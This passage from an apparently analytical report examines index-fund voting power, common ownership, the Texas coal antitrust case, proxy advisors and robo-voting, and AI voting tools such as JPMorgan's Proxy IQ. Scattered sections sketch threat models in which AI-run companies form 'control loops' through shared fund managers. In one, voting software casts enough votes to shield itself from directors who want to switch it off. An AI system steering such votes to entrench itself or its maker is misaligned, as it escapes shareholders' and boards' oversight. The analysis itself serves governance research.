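The three managers vote differently. *Divergent Mandates* shows that State Street opposed 10.7% of directors in 2025 and Vanguard under 5%, while BlackRock abstained 532 times. These figures are weak evidence of how the managers vote in contested elections. Statistical studies of voting records suggest that the three still vote more like one another than like other investors. One study that Bebchuk and Hirst cite sorted fund managers into three groups, much like political parties, and put all of the Big Three in the same group. Another found that BlackRock and Vanguard had similar outlooks.

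Open coordination would be risky for the big fund managers. *SEC spares fund giants charges but warns on Exxon climate campaign* (Almazora, 2026) explains that investors with more than 5% of a company can disclose their stake on a short form, Schedule 13G, if they don't intend to influence control. Otherwise they must file the much more demanding Schedule 13D. In October 2026 the SEC warned the managers that they could lose the right to use the short form if they joined campaigns to replace directors. The warning followed an investigation of a climate coalition that had backed a hedge fund's successful campaign to replace three Exxon directors in 2021.

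That gives the managers a strong reason not to agree on votes in advance, but they can vote alike without an agreement. They hold nearly the same companies, charge similar fees and face the same pressure to avoid fights with executives. If they also used the same AI voting system, or different systems built on the same model, their votes could become even more alike.

In 2019 Vanguard transferred the right to vote the shares of 31% of its equity funds from its own stewardship group to the outside firms that ran those funds. Herrmann and colleagues compared votes before and after the change, holding the fund, the company and the proposal constant, and found that the outside firms opposed management more often. When a proxy advisor and management disagreed, the outside firms were 21% less likely than Vanguard's group to support management. Only around 15% of the outside firms seemed to rely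 entirely on proxy advisors.

The outside firms mostly pick shares for a living, so they may care more about individual companies. Herrmann and colleagues doubt that this explains everything, because the difference was about twice as large as the one earlier research found between index and active funds. The funds and their savers stayed the same and only the person casting the vote changed, so replacing a stewardship team with an AI system might change votes just as much, although the direction can't be inferred from this study.

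BlackRock has also split its stewardship work between two teams, which now publish separate reports (Romanek, 2026, *The “Big 3” Institutional Investors Publish Their 2025 Stewardship Reports*). A split weakens the index funds' combined vote only if it divides those funds between the teams. If one team handled all the index funds and the other all the active ones, BlackRock's total vote would be divided, but its index funds would still vote together. Investors can divide the vote further by choosing a voting policy for their part of a fund, as more than half a million investors in Vanguard funds now do (Vanguard, 2026).

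Separate teams also need to make their decisions independently. Two teams that bought the same voting system and accepted its advice would in effect be a single voter. But if each team gave its system different instructions, the same technology could produce more disagreement than seventy people applying one company policy.

### How AI companies enter the funds

When an AI company joins an index, every fund that tracks the index must buy the company's shares. Companies used to wait months or longer after listing to join an index, but some indexes now have faster rules for very large ones. Chief Investment Officer's *Closing the Representation Gap* explains that private funding lets companies grow huge before they list, so an index that adds them only at its next regular review can miss a large part of the market.

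Anthropic, the developer of Claude, went public in mid-November 2026 and is due to join the Nasdaq-100 on December 21. MarketWatch's *Anthropic is getting fast-tracked into the Nasdaq-100* (2026) reports that it is joining under the same fast-track rules SpaceX used earlier in the year. More than 200 investment products with over $800 billion in assets follow the index, according to Inquisitr's *Anthropic to join Nasdaq-100, with roughly $6 billion in fund buying expected* (2026). The $6 billion in fund buying is a market estimate, and Parekh (2026), in *AI*, cites a JPMorgan forecast of more than $12 billion.

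Even the higher figure is less than 1% of Anthropic, which is worth well over $1 trillion. Many indexes count only a company's free float, the shares that outsiders can readily trade, and a newly listed company usually has few of those. Passive funds would have to buy more as founders, employees and early investors sold their shares. For now, index entry gives passive funds very little say over Anthropic's board.

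Invesco, rather than the Big Three, would receive most of the first of these votes, because a single fund, Invesco QQQ, accounts for about $4.5 billion of the $6 billion estimate. If Invesco or any other manager used a voting system built on Claude, Claude would be advising on votes for the board of Anthropic, the company that made it.

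## Common ownership and who owns the fund managers

The funds that will buy Anthropic's shares already own some of its competitors, including Alphabet and Microsoft. Economists call it common ownership when the same investors hold large stakes in several firms, often rivals. If one airline cuts its fares to win passengers from another, a fund that owns only the first airline may gain. For a fund that owns both, the first airline's gains come mostly at the second's expense, and the lower fares reduce their combined profit. Some economists therefore argue that companies with the same large owners compete less.

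### Measuring shared ownership

Antitrust authorities usually measure concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI), the sum of the squares of the firms' market shares in percentage points. Two airlines that split a route equally score 50² + 50² = 5,000, and a monopolist scores 10,000. The HHI treats the two airlines as full rivals even if they have the same shareholders. A modified index (MHHI) accounts for shared ownership, and the "MHHI delta" is the amount by which the MHHI exceeds the HHI.

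The theory assumes that managers run a company for its shareholders, give more weight to those with more votes, and take account of what those shareholders own elsewhere:

MHHI delta = Σ sⱼ sₖ × (Σᵢ γᵢⱼ βᵢₖ) / (Σᵢ γᵢⱼ βᵢⱼ)

Here sⱼ and sₖ are the market shares of firms j and k, γᵢⱼ is investor i's share of control over firm j (usually its share of the votes), and βᵢₖ is the investor's share of firm k's profits. The outer sum covers every pair of different firms, once in each direction. The fraction is the value firm j's managers put on a dollar of firm k's profit, compared with a dollar of their own firm's profit.

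Suppose that airlines A and B each carry half the passengers on a route, and one fund owns 20% of each. A's founder owns 40% of A, a different founder owns 40% of B, and thousands of investors too small to affect the sums own the rest. The top of the fraction is 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04, because only the fund owns both airlines. The bottom is 0.2² + 0.4² = 0.20. A's managers therefore value a dollar of B's profit at 20 cents, and B's managers value A's profit at the same rate. Each direction adds 50 × 50 × 0.2 = 500 points, so the MHHI delta is 1,000. For comparison, under the American merger guidelines of 2010, a rise of more than 200 points in such a concentrated market was presumed to increase market power.

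Suppose that both founders sell their shares to small investors. The fund still owns 20% of each airline, but the bottom of the fraction falls to 0.04, so the fraction rises to 1. A's managers now care as much about B's profit as about A's. The MHHI delta rises to 5,000, and the modified index reaches 10,000, the score of a monopoly. A 20% stake leads to this extreme result because managers are assumed to ignore small shareholders, even when those shareholders own 80% of the company and could outvote the fund.

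### The dispute over air fares

Azar, Schmalz and Tecu (2014), in *Anticompetitive Effects of Common Ownership*, applied the index to American airlines and found that common ownership added concentration equal to ten times the authorities' threshold. They then compared each route with itself over time, which rules out fixed differences such as distance, and found that fares rose where the competing airlines' owners came to overlap more. In the version published in 2018, they estimated that fares on the average route were 3% to 7% higher than they would have been with separate owners. Tecu (2021), in *"Anticompetitive Effects of Common Ownership" at Seven Years*, describes this as potentially the first empirical evidence for the theory.

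Overlap and fares could also rise together for other reasons, such as an investor buying into several airlines because it expects fares to go up. To address this, Azar, Schmalz and Tecu (2015) used BlackRock's 2009 purchase of Barclays Global Investors, another large fund manager. The deal put two sets of airline shares under one manager, presumably for reasons unrelated to fares on particular routes. In a further revision, Azar and colleagues (2017) reported that the link with fares held even when they counted only the ownership changes that came from combining two large investors.

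Three other economists, Dennis, Gerardi and Schenone, re-analysed the data and concluded that common ownership does not reduce competition among airlines. They objected that the index multiplies ownership by market shares, and their "placebo" tests suggested that the market shares alone produced the correlation. Schmalz and Tecu published a reply disputing those tests. Still, the index partly reflects the fares it is supposed to explain, because an airline that raises its fares usually loses passengers, which changes its market share. VoxEU, a site where economists summarise their research, lists this among the main criticisms of the method.

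The most important follow-up for index funds is *Revisiting the Anticompetitive Effects of Common Ownership*, by Azar, one of the original researchers, and Vives. They found that fares rose with overlapping ownership among airlines but fell with overlapping ownership between airlines and other industries. One possible reason is that an investor who also owns hotels, or companies whose staff travel, loses money on those holdings when fares rise. Common ownership by the Big Three, which hold stakes in nearly every industry, was associated with lower fares, while common ownership by other shareholders was associated with higher fares. The result for the Big Three was not statistically significant in every test. Still, index funds may not be responsible even if common ownership does raise fares.

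Economists have suggested several ways shared owners could soften competition. They could ask executives to hold back, which would be legally risky. They could vote for pay plans that reward executives for the whole industry's profits, so that beating a rival earns them nothing extra. Or they could do nothing, since an investor who owns all the airlines has no reason to press any one board to win passengers, as the owner of a single airline would. Doing nothing is the most plausible route for index funds, which spend very little on overseeing any one company, and it doesn't require anyone to intend the result. But it softens competition only if it affects the executives who set prices, through their pay or their fear of losing their jobs, and a correlation between ownership and fares doesn't show that it does.

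### The coal lawsuit

American courts are considering a version of the theory in which the owners actively influence the companies. Eleven states led by Texas sued the Big Three in November 2024, and two more joined later. Climate Litigation Database's *Texas v. BlackRock, Inc* summarises the filings. The states allege that the three managers used their combined shares in coal companies, including the votes, to make those companies cut production, and that this raised prices. The case rests mainly on two federal laws. Section 7 of the Clayton Act forbids acquiring or using shares in ways that may substantially lessen competition, and section 1 of the Sherman Act forbids agreements that restrain trade.

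In August 2025 Judge Kernodle let most of the case go ahead. MLex, a legal news service, reports that the three managers owned roughly 24% to 34% of nine large coal companies, with two exceptions, and that he considered this plausibly enough to influence them. He also cited the managers' membership of climate groups, public statements and votes against coal company directors over climate disclosure. ThinkAdvisor's *BlackRock, State Street, Vanguard Must Face Antitrust Suit* (2025) quotes BlackRock calling the theory "absurd" and State Street calling it "new and dangerous". At this stage a judge decides only whether the allegations would break the law if they were true, so the states still have to prove them.

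Vanguard settled in February 2026 for $29.5 million and denied wrongdoing, according to Insurance Journal's *Vanguard Settles Collusion Suit for $29.5 Million* (2026). It also accepted five years of "passivity commitments". It will not press companies to cut carbon emissions, and it will make reasonable efforts to offer its investors a choice of how their shares are voted. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Vanguard Settles on ESG* (2026) singles out Vanguard's promise not to influence companies by selling their shares or threatening to. This promise changes little for most of Vanguard's funds because they are index funds, which can't freely sell shares anyway.

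An odder commitment requires Vanguard's stewardship staff to vote solely for the best long-term returns for each fund's investors. A fund that owns every coal company might earn its best returns if they all produced less and charged more, which is what the states were complaining about. A human employee would know that the states didn't want that outcome, but an AI voting system given the same objective might not account for that unless someone told it to.

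BlackRock and State Street kept fighting the case, and in March 2026 they asked the judge to rule for them on part of it without a trial, arguing that the law bars the states' claims for damages. The states answered that only Iowa and Nebraska were seeking damages on behalf of indirect purchasers, people who had not bought directly from the coal companies (MLex's *State plaintiffs oppose judgment in US ESG antitrust litigation* (2026) quotes the filing). MLex also reported that the two managers replied in May that the states had defended almost none of the damages in their complaint. Texas has since elected a new attorney general, who according to Law360's *Attys Consider Corporate Implications Of Blue Texas* has promised more regulation of industry and more consumer protection. The new attorney general may view the case differently.

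SIFMA, the financial industry's trade group, fears a broader ruling. Its *State of Texas, et al. v. BlackRock, et. al* (2025) describes the issue as whether passive investors can violate section 7 just by owning shares in competing companies. Kernodle did not have to rule that they can, because the states had alleged dozens of specific acts. If a court did rule that way, almost any broad index fund would be at legal risk, since an index such as the S&P 500 includes many competing companies.

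### One voter above many firms

In both the airline research and the coal case, influence runs in one direction, from the fund manager to the many companies whose shares it holds. Even if everything in the states' complaint were true, the coal companies would not have been governing one another.

A shared fund manager makes a control loop easier to form. For each of 500 companies to influence all the others directly, there would have to be links between 124,750 pairs of companies. If one manager votes at all 500, a company that can influence the manager can reach the other 499 through it. A company might do this by influencing what the manager's staff or software read, by owning the manager, or by having a say in who sits on its board.

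Vanguard's US funds own the company, whose shares are not traded on the stock market. Savers own the funds, and Vanguard's staff run them. The funds' trustees also sit on Vanguard's board. Savers can vote for the trustees, but American mutual funds, unlike listed companies, generally don't have to hold elections every year, so years can pass between votes.

This arrangement is partly circular, since the funds own the company that runs them. But savers own the funds and could replace the trustees, so the ownership loop isn't closed. The arrangement also protects Vanguard well from outside companies, because an AI-run firm with billions to spend could not buy a seat on its board. Its internal weakness is that millions of savers with small accounts are unlikely to organise against the trustees, so Vanguard's executives and the trustees answer mainly to one another.

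### The index funds that own BlackRock and State Street

BlackRock and State Street are in the S&P 500, so index funds hold their shares, including funds that the two companies run. The holdings below come from Boardroom Alpha's *BlackRock Inc*, which uses the quarterly reports that large investors file in the United States, and from PortfolioSavvy, a data site with figures for the end of 2025.

| Holder | Share of BlackRock | Share of State Street |
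|---|---|---|
| Vanguard | 8.3% | 13% |
| BlackRock | 4.5% | 8.6% |
| State Street | 4.2% | 4.7% |
| Big Three together | 17% | 26% |

The companies' own lists of large shareholders look quite different. In its proxy statement, the document a company sends shareholders before its annual meeting, BlackRock (2026) names only two holders above 5%, its own funds (6.17%) and Kuwait's sovereign wealth fund (5.14%). The first figure comes from a February 2024 filing and the second from a July 2020 filing. State Street (2026) names only BlackRock, with 8.99%, also from a 2024 filing.

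Vanguard, the largest shareholder in both companies and the biggest voter in their board elections, appears in neither official table. A footnote in State Street's proxy statement explains that Vanguard reorganised in January 2026 and that some of its units now report their holdings separately. In March Vanguard reported owning 0% of State Street, down from 37.2 million shares (13.43%) in its previous filing. None of the units had reported a stake of its own by early April. SecForm4's *VANGUARD GROUP INC 13D and 13G filings for State Street Corporation* labels the change a sale and the position "closed". Vanguard's funds almost certainly still hold most of those shares, because they have to track indexes that include State Street.

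### Who votes a manager's shares in itself

BlackRock's stewardship team works for BlackRock's executives, who answer to BlackRock's board. If the team voted the BlackRock shares held by BlackRock's funds, it would be helping to choose its own bosses. Delaware's exemption for shares that a company votes on someone else's behalf might well allow this. To avoid the conflict, BlackRock has an "independent third party voting service provider" make the voting recommendations on these shares, according to its proxy statement.

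Having an outside firm vote these shares makes it harder for BlackRock's executives to use their clients' shares to keep themselves in office, but it doesn't return the vote to the clients. The outside firm has no money invested in BlackRock, and BlackRock presumably chooses and pays it, so the firm has some reason not to offend BlackRock. The firm could also use an AI voting system. The conflict of interest would then be smaller than if BlackRock voted the shares itself, but there might still be no active human principal.

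State Street's funds hold less than 5% of State Street, which is too little to appear in its table of large shareholders. According to the proxy statement, employees can direct the votes on the company shares in their retirement plan accounts. If an employee gives no instructions, the plan's trustee votes those shares in the same proportions as the shares of employees who did, a practice known as mirror voting. In this case, it gives more weight to the choices of the employees who respond, but gives management no extra votes.

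BlackRock's arrangement for its own shares doesn't extend to its rivals' shares. BlackRock reported that it had the power to vote 22.3 million of the 24.9 million State Street shares it held, and its stewardship staff presumably decide those votes as they would at any other company. State Street votes on BlackRock's board in the same way. Each manager therefore has a small say in who runs the other, and they could reward each other with lenient votes without discussing it. Such a bargain would be hard to detect in voting records, because both managers support most directors everywhere.

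### Whether the fund managers already form a control loop

BlackRock and State Street can't choose each other's boards, so they don't form a control loop. If new management at BlackRock wanted to replace State Street's directors, it would start with about 8.6% of the votes and, if every share voted, would need more than 41% from other shareholders. State Street would start with only 4.2% of the votes at BlackRock.

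The result is less clear if the Big Three all vote together. They would need just under a third of the remaining votes for a majority at State Street and about 40% at BlackRock, which is achievable in a close contest. But by coordinating they could lose the right to use the SEC's short disclosure form, and Vanguard would have little reason to help the other two choose each other's boards. Vanguard is the largest shareholder of both rivals, and neither can buy any part of Vanguard, so the arrangement looks more like a hierarchy with Vanguard at the top than a ring.

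For now, elections at these companies are rarely close. BlackRock reported that shareholders elected all of its nominees at the annual meeting in May 2026. There was one nominee for each of the 19 board seats listed by Boardroom Alpha.

The cross-holdings could matter more if AI systems decided the Big Three's votes. The boards of BlackRock and State Street can order their staff to take votes back from software. But the software would be casting up to 17% of the votes in BlackRock's board elections and 26% in State Street's. In an ordinary election, that would not be enough to remove directors who wanted to switch the software off, but it could be if a rival slate were running against them.

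## Proxy advisors and votes cast without review

Fund managers automated much of their voting long before AI systems could read a ballot. A manager gives a proxy advisor its voting instructions once, and the advisor's software then fills in and submits thousands of ballots unless someone at the manager intervenes. A vote can therefore already be cast without anyone at the manager reviewing it, though researchers and the industry disagree about how often this happens.

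### How voting became a duty

The practice grew out of American rules about a manager's duty to its clients. In 1988 the Department of Labor, which oversees private pension plans, wrote in its "Avon letter" that managing a plan's shares included voting them, for the exclusive benefit of the plan's members. Daly recounts that when the SEC adopted a voting rule for investment managers in 2003, it said their duty of care required them to "vote client proxies". It added in the same paragraph that a manager who skipped some votes wouldn't necessarily breach the duty, for instance if voting cost the client more than it was worth. Even so, almost all managers' policies came to promise a vote on every ballot. Mutual funds also had to start publishing their votes.

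Managers sometimes have a conflict of interest in a vote. A firm that runs a company's pension plan, for example, might not want to vote against that company's executives. In 2004 SEC staff wrote letters to ISS and a smaller advisor, Egan-Jones, indicating that managers could avoid such conflicts by voting as an independent advisor recommended. BlackRock applies the same idea when it uses an outside firm for votes on its own shares. But managers also handed over ordinary votes in which they had no conflict, and Daly admits that the SEC was slow to respond. Its staff withdrew both letters in September 2018, according to *Proxy Advisors and Market Power*, a Manhattan Institute study by the law professor Paul Rose.

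Managers had practical reasons to keep paying for advice. Vanguard alone voted on nearly 169,000 items in 2018, according to *Should We Worry About Robo-Voting?*, an article by the finance professors John Matsusaka and Chong Shu on the CLS Blue Sky Blog. Their earlier paper, *Does Proxy Advice Allow Funds to Cast Informed Votes?* (2022), pointed out that sending thousands of votes to hundreds of companies is costly, and that advisors usually sell this delivery service together with their recommendations. Most funds would gain very little from a better vote, so they may sensibly buy the package for the delivery and the legal cover, without caring much whether the advice is good.

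Two firms, ISS and Glass Lewis, do most of this business. Shu (2020) worked out which advisor each American mutual fund used from the layout of its published voting record. This was possible because the SEC had set no standard format and each advisor's software laid out the records differently. By this method, ISS served 63% of the market by assets in 2017 and Glass Lewis 28%. Their combined share in 2007 was 96.5%.

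### From policy to ballot

Suppose a manager uses Glass Lewis's voting platform, Viewpoint, and owns shares in a company whose annual meeting is on a Friday. The manager chose a voting policy before the season began, perhaps years before. The policy may be Glass Lewis's standard one, a ready-made alternative such as the Catholic or public pension policy, or a set of rules written for that manager alone.

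The company publishes its proxy statement two or three months before the meeting, and Glass Lewis's analysts later issue a report with their standard recommendations. If the fund manager has its own policy, software applies it to the analysts' data. Glass Lewis's *Custom Policy for Proxy Voting* advertises that the customised recommendations are generally ready within four hours of the standard report.

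Viewpoint then fills in the ballot with whichever recommendations apply. If nobody at the manager acts on it, the platform submits it on a date the manager set in advance. *Custom Proxy Voting Advice* (Hu, Malenko and Zytnick, 2026) reports that most funds set that date three days before the voting deadline. For a Friday meeting the deadline is Thursday, so the ballot goes in on Monday. Most of the other funds either submit as soon as the recommendation arrives or switch automatic submission off.

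Staff can override the pre-filled choices, but Daly remarked that overriding any default takes effort. If a company publishes a reply to Glass Lewis's report after the vote is already in, someone has to notice the reply and go back to the ballot.

The SEC addressed this problem in 2019. It suggested that managers check a sample of pre-filled ballots before submission and review contested ones more closely, and it considered making advisors disable pre-filled votes on contested matters. Its final rule, in July 2020, did not restrict automatic voting because a ban might raise costs and leave managers short of time. The SEC instead advised managers to consider a company's reply if they learned of it before the deadline. In 2022, under a new administration, it rescinded most of the restrictions it had placed on the advisors.

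### What agreement with ISS proves

A high rate of agreement between an investor and its proxy advisor proves little about whether the investor reviews its votes, although counting agreement is the simplest test. Most items are routine, and advisors and managements usually agree about them. Suppose ISS sides with management on 950 of 1,000 items. An investor that carefully reviews every item, backs management on the same 950 and disagrees with ISS on 20 of the other 50 would still match ISS 98% of the time.

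Investors may vote with ISS simply because a director is plainly bad, so Shu compared ISS's customers with investors who voted on the same proposals but didn't buy its advice. In 2012 ISS's customers were 17% more likely than the others to vote against a director when ISS recommended it, and by 2017 the gap had grown to 27%. Customers might have chosen ISS because they already agreed with it, so Shu also followed fund groups that changed platform. The 32 that moved to ISS agreed with it 22% more often in contentious director elections afterwards, and the 46 that left agreed with it 20% less often.

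Earlier researchers, including Peter Iliev and Michelle Lowry in 2015, lacked data on who bought the advice. According to Shu, most of their estimates of the share of votes ISS could sway were between 19% and 25%, though one team found only 6% to 10%.

All these figures measure influence, which isn't the same as robo-voting. A manager who reads ISS's case against a director and finds it convincing is still using judgement.

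Shu found a smaller effect when ISS agreed with management. Its agreement made customers 2% more likely to support management, when support already exceeded 90%. Shu cites a remark by BlackRock's head of corporate governance that the firm didn't closely review every shareholder proposal, only those where proxy advisors had identified an issue. So a manager with its own staff and policy may still rely on an advisor to decide which ballots deserve attention, and its staff may never read the ballots of a company that the advisors never criticise.

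### Counting the robo-voters

Researchers usually count an investor as a robo-voter only if it almost never departs from the advice, and the totals depend heavily on the cut-off. The American Council for Capital Formation, which Matsusaka and Shu describe as a corporate-funded think tank, found 175 managers with more than $5 trillion in assets that voted with ISS over 95% of the time. With a cut-off of 99%, it found 82 managers with just over $1.3 trillion. About three quarters of the assets in the first total therefore belonged to managers who disagreed with ISS more than once in every hundred votes. Companies that dislike the advisors' recommendations have an interest in making the problem look large.

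Rose counted 114 institutional investors, with more than $5 trillion in total, that voted in lockstep with ISS or Glass Lewis in 2020. That was about 6% fewer than in 2019, although 33 of the 114 had not done so that year. Most did not clearly tell their own investors how they voted. Rose's publisher, the Manhattan Institute, is a conservative think tank, and American conservatives have led the recent campaign against proxy advisors.

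In a letter to the SEC, Shu estimated that the share of ISS's customers who followed it blindly rose from 12% in 2006 to 23% in 2017. Fund groups that offered index funds were 10% more likely than others to do so. Matsusaka and Shu later examined over 65 million votes cast by 14,582 mutual funds from 2008 to 2021, again identifying each fund's advisor from its filings. In 2021 about a third of fund families followed one source's recommendations at least 99% of the time. The source was ISS for 22% of families, Glass Lewis for 4% and the company's own management for 6%. Only 20% of families followed one source at least 99.9% of the time. Most of the growth came before 2013, and the rate has been roughly stable since.

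These families are mostly small. Robo-voters have cast around 2% of the votes in recent years, according to CLS Blue Sky Blog, and their combined share exceeded the winning margin in fewer than 2% of elections. That second figure probably overstates any one advisor's influence, because the robo-voters did not all follow the same advice. The families that copied management come closest to what a control loop would need, since their votes already depended on what management wanted, but they cast only 0.1% of the votes in 2021.

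The true figures are probably higher. Matsusaka and Shu left out pension funds, which they suspect often robo-vote, and funds that watch a few issues closely and automate the rest of their votes. They also point out that robo-voters matter most in close elections, which may be the ones that most affect how companies are run.

The advisors and some of their clients say the problem is exaggerated. At an SEC meeting in 2018, the chief executive of ISS said that 87% of the shares it voted followed clients' own policies, and a lawyer for one investment manager called robo-voting "a red herring". ISS earns its income from these clients, so its figure warrants as much caution as its critics' figures. But it is compatible with Matsusaka and Shu's results. A third of fund families can be robo-voters while most shares follow customised policies, because the managers that customise tend to be the large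 ones.

### Customised policies and unopened ballots

Hu, Malenko and Zytnick had better data than earlier researchers. Glass Lewis gave them anonymous records of the ballots that 333 institutions cast through Viewpoint from 2011 to 2017, including the date of each submission. A person must have been involved in any ballot that was not submitted on the automatic date, and the rest probably went in untouched. Glass Lewis has a commercial interest in the results, though the researchers wrote in the 2024 version of their paper, *Custom Proxy Voting Advice*, that they had nothing to disclose.

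They found that about 80% of funds received customised recommendations and that funds submitted only 36% of ballots manually. Among funds on the standard policy, 95.4% of automatic ballots matched Glass Lewis's standard advice on every item. The figure should have been 100%, but it includes some manual ballots that happened to be submitted on the automatic date. Among funds with customised policies, only 74.5% of automatic ballots matched, and only 58.6% did when the ballot included an environmental or social proposal. Institutions that had made only a few changes to the standard policy still matched it on 80% to 90% of automatic ballots.

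These results undermine the common practice, followed by Iliev and Lowry among others, of treating a departure from standard advice as a sign that a fund had done its own research. A fund with a customised policy can depart from the standard advice on a quarter of its ballots without anyone reading any of them, and a fund that follows the standard advice may have read the ballot and agreed. To tell whether anyone thought about a vote, researchers need to know how the fund submitted its ballot and who wrote its rules, which the voting record doesn't show.

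An automatic vote can still have an active human principal if someone wrote a precise rule for it. A rule to vote against directors who sit on more than four boards, for example, leaves nothing else to decide. But if the rule is to support "the candidates most likely to raise the company's value", almost all of the decision falls to whoever applies it, whether that is a Glass Lewis analyst or an AI system. Most contested board elections are decided under broad rules like this, because it is hard to write a precise rule in advance for choosing between two rival slates.

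People also step in most often when elections are contested. Hu, Malenko and Zytnick found that the same fund was substantially more likely to vote manually when a meeting involved a proxy contest or when an advisor opposed management. Manual voting also rose sharply the first time a company had a contentious meeting. Funds with customised policies shifted their attention towards contentious meetings more than other funds did, apparently because their rules handled routine meetings or alerted staff to exceptions.

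If this pattern still holds, most automatic votes are cast in elections that a control loop would have little need to influence. The evidence is weakened by the fact that the data end in 2017 and that manual submission doesn't show that anyone thought about the vote.

### Small funds and giant managers

The investors that robo-vote are partly different from the index funds that dominate shareholder voting. The fund families that follow an advisor on nearly everything are mostly small. The Big Three, with about a quarter of the votes at a typical S&P 500 company, mostly apply voting policies written by their own stewardship teams. An investor with the Big Three's voting power that followed an advisor as closely as these small families do would be very dangerous, but no such investor exists at the moment.

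The two groups share some voting technology. Shu's method identified BlackRock as a user of ISS's voting platform, ProxyExchange, in 2019. Such a platform can fill in ballots from a client's own policy as easily as from ISS's. A large manager that wanted to automate more of its votes might therefore need only to change its settings and internal rules.

### How cheap advice can crowd out research

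Advice can worsen the outcome of a shareholder vote even if the advisor knows more than any of its customers. Andrey Malenko and Nadya Malenko explain why with a 2019 model in which shareholders can research a proposal themselves or buy an advisor's opinion. When many shareholders do their own research, their mistakes are partly independent and tend to cancel out, whereas an advisor's mistake reaches all of its customers at once. Each shareholder considers only its own costs and benefits, and so ignores what the others lose when it buys advice instead of forming an independent opinion.

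In a simplified example, five equal shareholders vote on a proposal that is either good or bad for the company. A shareholder who does the research judges it correctly 70% of the time. The advisor is right 75% of the time and costs less than the research, so each shareholder has a reason to follow the advisor instead.

| Shareholders who follow the advisor | Chance of the right result |
|---|---|
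| None | 84% |
| 1 | 85% |
| 2 | 82% |
| 3 or more | 75% |

If one shareholder follows the advisor, the result improves slightly, because the advisor is better informed than that shareholder. Once three shareholders follow the advisor, it decides the vote alone, and the other two are wasting their money on research. But if the advisor were much better, and right 90% of the time, all five shareholders would do better to follow it than to do their own research.

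It is doubtful whether real advice has been good enough, at least in ISS's case. Matsusaka and Shu studied over 6 million votes by 155 fund families from 2004 to 2017. They treated a family as informed about a company if it had downloaded the proxy statement from the SEC's website before the meeting, and compared the votes of informed, advised and uninformed funds. Glass Lewis's advice generally moved votes in the same direction as being informed did, while ISS's more often moved them in the opposite direction. Downloads are an imperfect measure, since a fund could get the same information elsewhere, but this should have made the effect of being informed harder to detect.

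Matsusaka and Shu's tentative explanation is that ISS slanted its advice to please funds with social and environmental goals. Those funds cared how ISS's other customers voted, while many of the others mainly wanted a cheap service for delivering their votes. A later theoretical paper, *Market for Proxy Advice* (Câmara, Matsusaka and Shu, 2025), showed that advisors competing for customers would fit their advice to the average investor's preferences, and that this could produce different results from a vote by fully informed shareholders. If Matsusaka and Shu are right about ISS, a determined minority of customers changed the votes of others who weren't paying attention. Companies run by AI might try to do the same, although they would need a different way to influence the advisor.

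Customised advice makes the crowding-out problem smaller, because clients with different rules receive different recommendations. Hu, Malenko and Zytnick also argue that it leaves staff more time for important votes. They say a ban on automatic submission could reduce research by making staff open every routine ballot. But Glass Lewis says it applies each client's rules to data from its own analysts. Its clients may disagree about how many boards a director should sit on, but they all rely on the same count of board seats. An error in that count, or a misleading figure from a company, could still affect all of them.

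### ISS and Glass Lewis in late 2026

Glass Lewis announced in October 2025 that it would stop issuing a single set of standard recommendations from 2027. The Irish Times' *Glass Lewis to end benchmark voting recommendations on proxy issues* (2025) reports that the firm will instead offer four perspectives, oriented towards management, governance, activism and sustainability. Glass Lewis cited a growing split between American and European investors, and a spokesperson linked the decision indirectly to Republican criticism, according to Mayer Brown's *Glass Lewis announces end to benchmark recommendations*.

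ISS has changed less. It began offering research without voting recommendations that same month, but Cooley's *ISS Governance Announces US 2026 Benchmark Policy Updates* (2025) notes that ISS had given no sign of abandoning its basic model.

Glass Lewis could presumably use its four perspectives to recommend different candidates to different clients in the same board election. *Glass Lewis To End Benchmark Proxy Voting Policy*, published by the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, forecasts less predictable results, including in contested elections. A company that persuaded one analyst would also gain fewer votes than before. But an investor could choose the management perspective, turn on automatic submission and never check its votes again. Those votes would then usually support whoever already ran the company, much like the votes of the few fund families that followed management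 in 2021.

American officials have put both firms under pressure. In December 2025 President Trump ordered several federal agencies to examine proxy advisors, and since late 2025 five states have sued ISS, alleging that it promoted sustainability at investors' expense. Morrison Foerster's *DOJ Withdraws 1987 ISS Business Review Letter, Thereby Signaling Continued Proxy-Advisor Scrutiny* (2026) reports that in August 2026 the Justice Department withdrew a 1987 letter in which it had said it did not intend to challenge ISS's business. The department cited the two firms' combined market share of over 90% and ISS's move into advising companies, but did not accuse ISS of breaking the law.

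The advisors have had some success in court. In June 2026 a federal judge blocked a Kansas law that would have imposed extra requirements on recommendations against management (Law360, *Kan. Proxy Adviser Law Blocked For Viewpoint Discrimination*).

ISS is also fighting an SEC subpoena for millions of lines of data on its clients' votes. ISS STOXX's *ISS Challenges Unconstitutional SEC Request for Client Voting Information* (2026) calls the subpoena unconstitutional, and ISS fears political retaliation. At a hearing in late October, the judge seemed reluctant to block the subpoena, according to Law360's *Judge Seems Unswayed By Fears SEC Seeks 'Enemies List'*. The data could show much more precisely how many investors follow ISS's advice without changes.

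None of this had visibly weakened ISS's influence by the 2026 voting season. In *Staying Alive*, Carter, Carlock and colleagues found that when ISS recommended against management, investor opposition was often as high as before or higher, despite new competition from AI voting systems.

On 23 September 2026, Glass Lewis completed a merger with Clarity AI, which sells sustainability data and AI analytics to financial institutions. Dina (2026) reports in *Glass Lewis and Clarity AI merge, with Madrid as their AI centre* that Glass Lewis serves more than 1,300 investment managers and pension funds, and that the combined company plans a single platform for investment analysis, governance research and voting. Many of those clients already let Glass Lewis's software submit their ballots, so if AI systems began to write the recommendations, the votes could change without any client altering a setting.

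## AI systems that analyse ballots and recommend votes

Some investors have stopped buying proxy advisors' recommendations and built AI systems to do the work. The best-known is Proxy IQ, which JPMorgan's asset management business introduced in January 2026 for votes at American companies. ESG Today's *JPMorgan Replaces Proxy Advisors with New Internal AI Platform* reports from a company memo that Proxy IQ gathers and analyses JPMorgan's own data on more than 3,000 annual meetings, so the firm no longer needs outside data or recommendations. According to the memo, JPMorgan was the first major investment firm to stop using outside advisors for its American votes.

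### Who decides JPMorgan's votes

Accounts differ on how much Proxy IQ decides. The law firm Paul, Weiss wrote that JPMorgan would rely on AI tools both to research companies and to "make voting decisions", but J.P. Morgan Asset Management's *Global proxy voting guidelines* (2026) leave the decisions to people. Committees of senior staff approve the voting policy every year. The policy fixes some votes in advance, and staff who want to depart from it must record their reasons. Staff decide other votes case by case, including those on contested board elections and mergers. An employee called the proxy administrator chooses which of these go to the portfolio managers who hold the shares and which the firm can settle from past experience.

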